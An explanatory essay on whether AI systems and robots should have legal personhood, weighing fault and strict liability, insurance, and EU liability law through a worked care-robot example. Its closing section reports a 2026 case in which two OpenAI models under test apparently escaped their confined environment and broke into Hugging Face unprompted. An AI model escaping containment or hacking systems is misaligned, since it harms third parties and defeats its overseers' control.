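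One option Chesterman sets out is "agency status" for systems used in areas such as trading and logistics. These systems could act on behalf of humans but never in their own name, and the humans would remain liable. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act already recognises contracts made by software without treating the software as a person. Van den Hoven van Genderen's care robot and search robot could both work on these terms. Chesterman would reconsider if a machine ever showed sustained consciousness, empathy and accountability.

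Alexander and colleagues also oppose personhood for current AI systems, partly because developers can copy, retrain and merge them. If a company runs a thousand copies of a model, it isn't clear which of them is the person that signed a contract. They also argue that company-style personality wouldn't achieve much, since AI companies can already set up subsidiaries.

But Alexander and colleagues expect some future systems to be different. People may want to marry companion robots, leave them money or free them from their owners, and the law can't easily allow this while it treats robots as objects. Company-style personality would not solve the problem, because it would belong to an organisation rather than to the robot, and the state could take it away. Alexander and colleagues therefore favour giving such systems the kind of personhood that human beings have, which is the first model the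 signatories rejected.

Their case depends on an uncertain prediction about how people will come to treat robots. Even if the prediction is right, it gives little support to the limited legal status that van den Hoven van Genderen proposed. A robot that only buys and sells usually doesn't need legal personality, and a robot that people want to marry would need far more rights than that status would give it.

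## Where the two sides part: liability gaps, insurance and accountability

Suppose a care robot that learns from experience tries a new way of lifting a patient out of bed and drops her, causing injuries that cost €200,000. No one can prove that the robot had a defect, or that its maker or the social service operating it was negligent. The European Parliament worried about this kind of accident in 2017, but the signatories of the open letter never said who should pay for it.

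### Who pays the patient

The patient's compensation depends on which rule applies:

| Rule | Who owes the money | Patient receives | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault liability | Nobody | €0 | €200,000 |
| Strict liability of the operator | The social service | €200,000, if the service can pay | €0, if the service can pay |
| Strict liability with compulsory insurance | The social service, through its insurer | €200,000 | €0 |
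| Electronic person with a €50,000 fund, no other party liable | The robot | €50,000 | €150,000 |

A patient who can't show that anyone was careless gets nothing under fault liability, despite the signatories' confidence that liability can be proved. The Parliament was therefore right that existing rules can fail victims.

But her claim fails because the law requires fault, not because the robot lacks legal personality. Strict liability would solve the problem as long as the social service had the money to pay. In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the Parliament, Bertolini (2025) recommended strict liability for high-risk AI systems, with a single operator responsible.

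Bertolini, a professor of private law, also warns that the lack of a special rule does not mean a lack of protection. If someone invented a time machine overnight and it injured a user the next day, a judge could still apply the ordinary rules on fault. He accepts that relying on general rules makes the outcome harder to predict. The rules on fault also only help a user who can show fault.

A supporter of electronic persons could rightly say that €50,000 is better than nothing. But a legislator able to create electronic persons could also make the operator strictly liable, and the patient would then receive four times as much. If the law made both the robot and the operator liable, the patient's protection would come from the operator's liability.

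In every case, the money comes from people or companies. Taxpayers or clients fund the social service, policyholders fund the insurer, and somebody has to put the €50,000 into the robot's fund. If the robot earned the money by charging for its work, its clients would pay and its owner would give up income.

### Whether insurance needs an electronic person

A robot can be insured without being a legal person, just as a car can. A car has a registration number and its keeper buys a policy, but the car doesn't need to own anything or owe anyone money. The insurance and public register that the European Parliament suggested in 2017 would have worked in much the same way.

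Liability insurance normally pays only what the policyholder owes, so if the law still required fault, the insurer of a blameless social service would owe the patient nothing. Compulsory liability insurance works in this example because the social service is strictly liable. A legislator could also require accident insurance that pays patients directly, regardless of fault.

Suppose there are 10,000 of these robots and one such accident a year for every 1,000 of them. The ten accidents cost €2 million, so the annual premium is €200 per robot before the insurer's expenses.

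Separate funds use money much less efficiently than insurance. Putting €50,000 behind each robot would tie up €500 million, yet the ten injured patients would receive only €500,000 between them, €1.5 million less than their losses. Funds large enough to cover each injury in full would tie up €2 billion to meet €2 million of damage a year. Electronic persons could buy insurance instead, which would compensate the patients in full. But the owners would still have to provide the €200 premiums, so the robots' legal status would change little except the name on the policy.

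The harder problem is that no one knows the accident rate of a new kind of robot. If five robots in every 1,000 caused such an accident each year, the premium would have to be €1,000. In *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), a resolution asking the Commission for a new law, the European Parliament thought the lack of data made it difficult for insurers to design suitable policies. It feared that the market alone would produce one-size-fits-all cover at disproportionately high prices, and wanted the Commission to work with insurers on better models. Making the robot a legal person would not give insurers any more data.

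### Incentives to prevent harm

Personhood could also affect how many accidents happen. Suppose a better grip sensor costs €80 per robot a year and halves the number of accidents. If the social service has to pay for all the damage, the sensor saves it an average of €100 per robot, so it is worth buying. If the service can lose only the €50,000 in the robot's fund, its expected loss is €50 per robot and the sensor saves just €25, so it would be cheaper to let the accidents happen. Nevejans warned of this danger, and Delvaux acknowledged it in 2018.

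Insurance can also weaken the incentive. If the insurer charges every operator €200 regardless of equipment, a social service that buys the €80 sensor pays no less for its insurance. To preserve the incentive, the insurer has to offer a discount for safer robots, which it can do only if it knows which ones are safer.

All this assumes that companies respond to the threat of paying damages, and the evidence for that is weaker than either side suggests. Bertolini reports no evidence that product liability makes companies invest more in safety beforehand, though he thinks safety legislation and reputation do matter. He also notes that the 1985 product liability directive led to few court cases and even fewer successful ones, which may be why it deterred so little. The unpaid €150,000 is therefore a stronger objection to an underfunded electronic person than the loss of deterrence, because it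 doesn't depend on how companies behave.

### When the robot orders supplies

If the same robot orders three boxes of dressings for €300, Van den Hoven van Genderen's rule of attribution is enough, because the supplier can bill the social service.

The case is harder if the robot orders 300 boxes by mistake, at a price of €30,000. If the order is attributed to the social service, the service has to pay, perhaps unless the supplier should have noticed the mistake. If the robot were an electronic person with a budget of €5,000, and it alone owed the debt, the supplier could lose €25,000.

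Legal personality would thus benefit the social service by limiting its loss, but only by passing the rest to the supplier. The social service is usually the better party to bear the loss, because it chose the robot and can restrict what the robot buys. It could also publish a spending limit, much like the registered sum in Pagallo's model.

Attribution leaves users exposed. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves clients to bear losses from its AI agent. It adds that the EU's new product liability rules make a company that sells an agent under its own brand strictly liable for injuries but not for lost money. A social service bound by a bad order might therefore have no claim against the robot's maker.

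In 2020, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider rules against contract terms that exclude liability, including in contracts between businesses. Such rules could help the social service recover its money from the maker. Suing the robot would not help, because it would have only the money the service had given it.

### What the EU did instead

The Commission published its strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, on 25 April 2018, two weeks after the open letter made the news. According to Bertolini, the strategy kept liability reform on the agenda and announced an expert group to examine the existing rules. Its measures did not include electronic personhood, but the timing alone doesn't show that the letter was the reason.

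*Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2019), by the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, was independent advice and did not bind the Commission. The group accepted much of the Parliament's argument about the problem but rejected its most famous suggestion, electronic personhood. It found that new technologies can make it harder for victims to claim compensation and that some of the resulting allocations of liability are unfair or inefficient, according to the *Expert Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence in the EU*, a summary on a German legal website. But it saw no need for a new legal personality and recommended strict liability for the operation of higher-risk systems, as the law firm Pinsent Masons reported.

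The European Parliament abandoned the suggestion on 20 October 2020, when it adopted its resolution on AI liability by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. Parliament said it was "not necessary to give legal personality to AI-systems" because the harm they cause nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. It asked for a law that would make operators of listed high-risk systems strictly liable and require them to hold insurance. It also opposed using public money for an EU compensation scheme to fill gaps in insurance.

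This proposal also avoided the shortfall that could arise under van den Hoven van Genderen's suggestion that liability vary with control. The Parliament distinguished between the frontend operator, such as the social service using the care robot, and the backend operator, such as a company that continuously supplies the robot's data and support. Both would be jointly and severally liable, so the patient could claim the full €200,000 from either. The operators would then divide the cost according to how much control each had.

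Even so, the patient might have received nothing under the Parliament's model. It associated high risk with systems that endanger strangers in public, as opposed to systems that people have agreed to use, such as surgical systems in hospitals. A care robot in a private home might therefore not have been on the high-risk list. For unlisted systems, the law would presume that the operator was at fault unless it proved that it had taken proper care. Strict liability would still apply if a system the Commission had not yet assessed caused repeated serious incidents. If the Commission then added the system to the list, the change would apply retroactively from the first proven incident.

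Instead of this law, the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive and a revision of the 1985 product liability directive in September 2022. The AI Liability Directive would have left national fault-based rules in place and helped victims use them, by requiring companies to disclose evidence and letting courts presume fault or causation in some cases. A presumption of fault might have helped the patient if the social service had broken its legal duties and hidden the evidence. If nobody had done anything wrong, she would still have received no compensation.

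Bertolini thought the proposed AI liability directive was worse than none, because it was complicated, offered claimants little and could obstruct a better law. The Commission announced in its 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposal, and formally did so in October 2025, according to the European Parliament's tracking page, *AI liability directive*.

The argument has continued in the Parliament, where Socialist and Green members called for new AI liability rules in an October 2026 debate (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. But the Act mainly covers what companies must do before harm occurs and contains no common rules on compensation, so it doesn't settle who pays the patient.

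### The new product liability directive

The revised product liability rules became law as Directive 2024/2853. They apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, so a robot sold by that date remains under the old rules.

The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. Januschewsky (2026) explains in *Neue Produkthaftung* that a manufacturer can be liable for faulty updates or missing security updates for as long as it controls the software. This partly addresses the Parliament's 2017 concern that a learning robot may have had no defect when it left the factory, because the manufacturer's responsibility no longer has to end there.

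Victims will also find it easier to prove their case. Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* describes new access to evidence and rebuttable presumptions that a product was defective or caused the damage. One presumption can apply when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The injured patient might use it to win against the robot's maker even though she couldn't prove a defect.

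The maker can still avoid liability by showing that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. National governments may opt out of this "development risk" defence, and Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that Finland excludes it while Germany keeps it. If the maker of the care robot proved that the defect was undiscoverable, the patient might receive €200,000 in Finland and nothing from the maker in Germany.

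Her protection also depends on whether her country has adopted the rules in time, because a directive generally can't create duties for private companies until national law includes them. Less than four months before the deadline of 9 December 2026, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve that had drafts, seven that had taken early steps, and five that had made no known progress. On 1 December, Nicolas (2026) wrote in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, on a German technology site, that the new rules would cover apps, software and AI from 9 December. Austria's consultation on its draft had ended on 12 November, but the government had still not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline, according to Januschewsky.

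Bertolini thinks the reform leaves the main weakness of the 1985 directive in place. A victim's claim still depends on the product being unsafe, but autonomous systems can cause harm even when they are carefully designed. The directive also excludes damage to the defective product, which may be the largest loss when an expensive machine destroys itself. He sees no other existing rule that would reliably make the designers of autonomous machines pay for the harm they cause.

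He doesn't conclude that robots should be persons, although he treats the Parliament's 2017 idea more favourably than the open letter did. He regards electronic personality as a legal device like the company, and thinks critics were mistaken to attack it as a claim about what robots are. He would judge it against the alternatives, and on that basis he prefers strict liability and insurance for present and foreseeable technology. This is a better argument than the letter's because it doesn't need to show that robot personality is impossible or absurd, but it applies only to civil liability. In a note, he leaves open whether personality could help in capital markets or in intellectual property, which van den Hoven van Genderen was exploring by 2022.

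### A real case from 2026

A recent accident gives some evidence on van den Hoven van Genderen's prediction that tracing responsibility would become harder. eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026) reported that in July 2026 two OpenAI models undergoing tests left their confined environment, which their developers had not anticipated. The models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Moon's *OpenAI admits its models hacked Hugging Face on their own* (2026) reported that Hugging Face disclosed the breach first, and that OpenAI said within days that its models were the source.

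So the public could quickly identify a responsible company, even though the models had acted on their own and surprised their makers. But that information came from OpenAI itself. A less open company might have kept quiet, and the victim might then have known only that someone had broken in. Rules on keeping logs and disclosing incidents would help identify the company in such cases, whereas giving the models legal personality would not have revealed where they came from.

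Identifying OpenAI also didn't settle whether it had to pay. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, wanted a way to hold companies accountable but was not taking legal action at that point, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026). A public interest law group sued OpenAI on 29 September, arguing that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. If the group can prove this, it may not need a new theory of liability for autonomous machines, because ignoring a known danger is an ordinary kind of fault.

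Without such proof, the outcome is less certain. Anthropic, a rival developer, has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*). The new EU directive would probably not have helped either, because it covers products that companies have put on the market or into service, and OpenAI was still testing the models. According to Stanciuc, Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the Parliament, wants a liability law that also covers testing and development.

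Van den Hoven van Genderen was right that a harmful act can be hard to trace to a particular human input or design decision. The European Parliament agreed in 2020 that this could become very difficult or even impossible. But a court doesn't need to find the line of code that caused the harm if the law holds whoever creates, maintains or controls the risk liable. The Parliament drew this conclusion, and the Hugging Face case suggests that the responsible company can be much easier to find than the exact cause.

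The evidence is mixed for his prediction that producers would stop accepting the risk. JPMorgan's terms fit it because they leave losses with the client, but the new directive makes software producers liable for injuries whether they accept the risk or not. Stanciuc reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has even suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

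An agent with no owner would be a harder case for the critics of personhood. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, argues that corporate liability doesn't cover such agents, and proposes an AI credit system. If an ownerless agent held money, legal personality might give its victims a debtor to sue, which strict liability doesn't do when there is no operator. They would still need a court that could reach the money. If the agent had no money, they would need a compensation fund, which can pay them whether or not the agent is a legal person.
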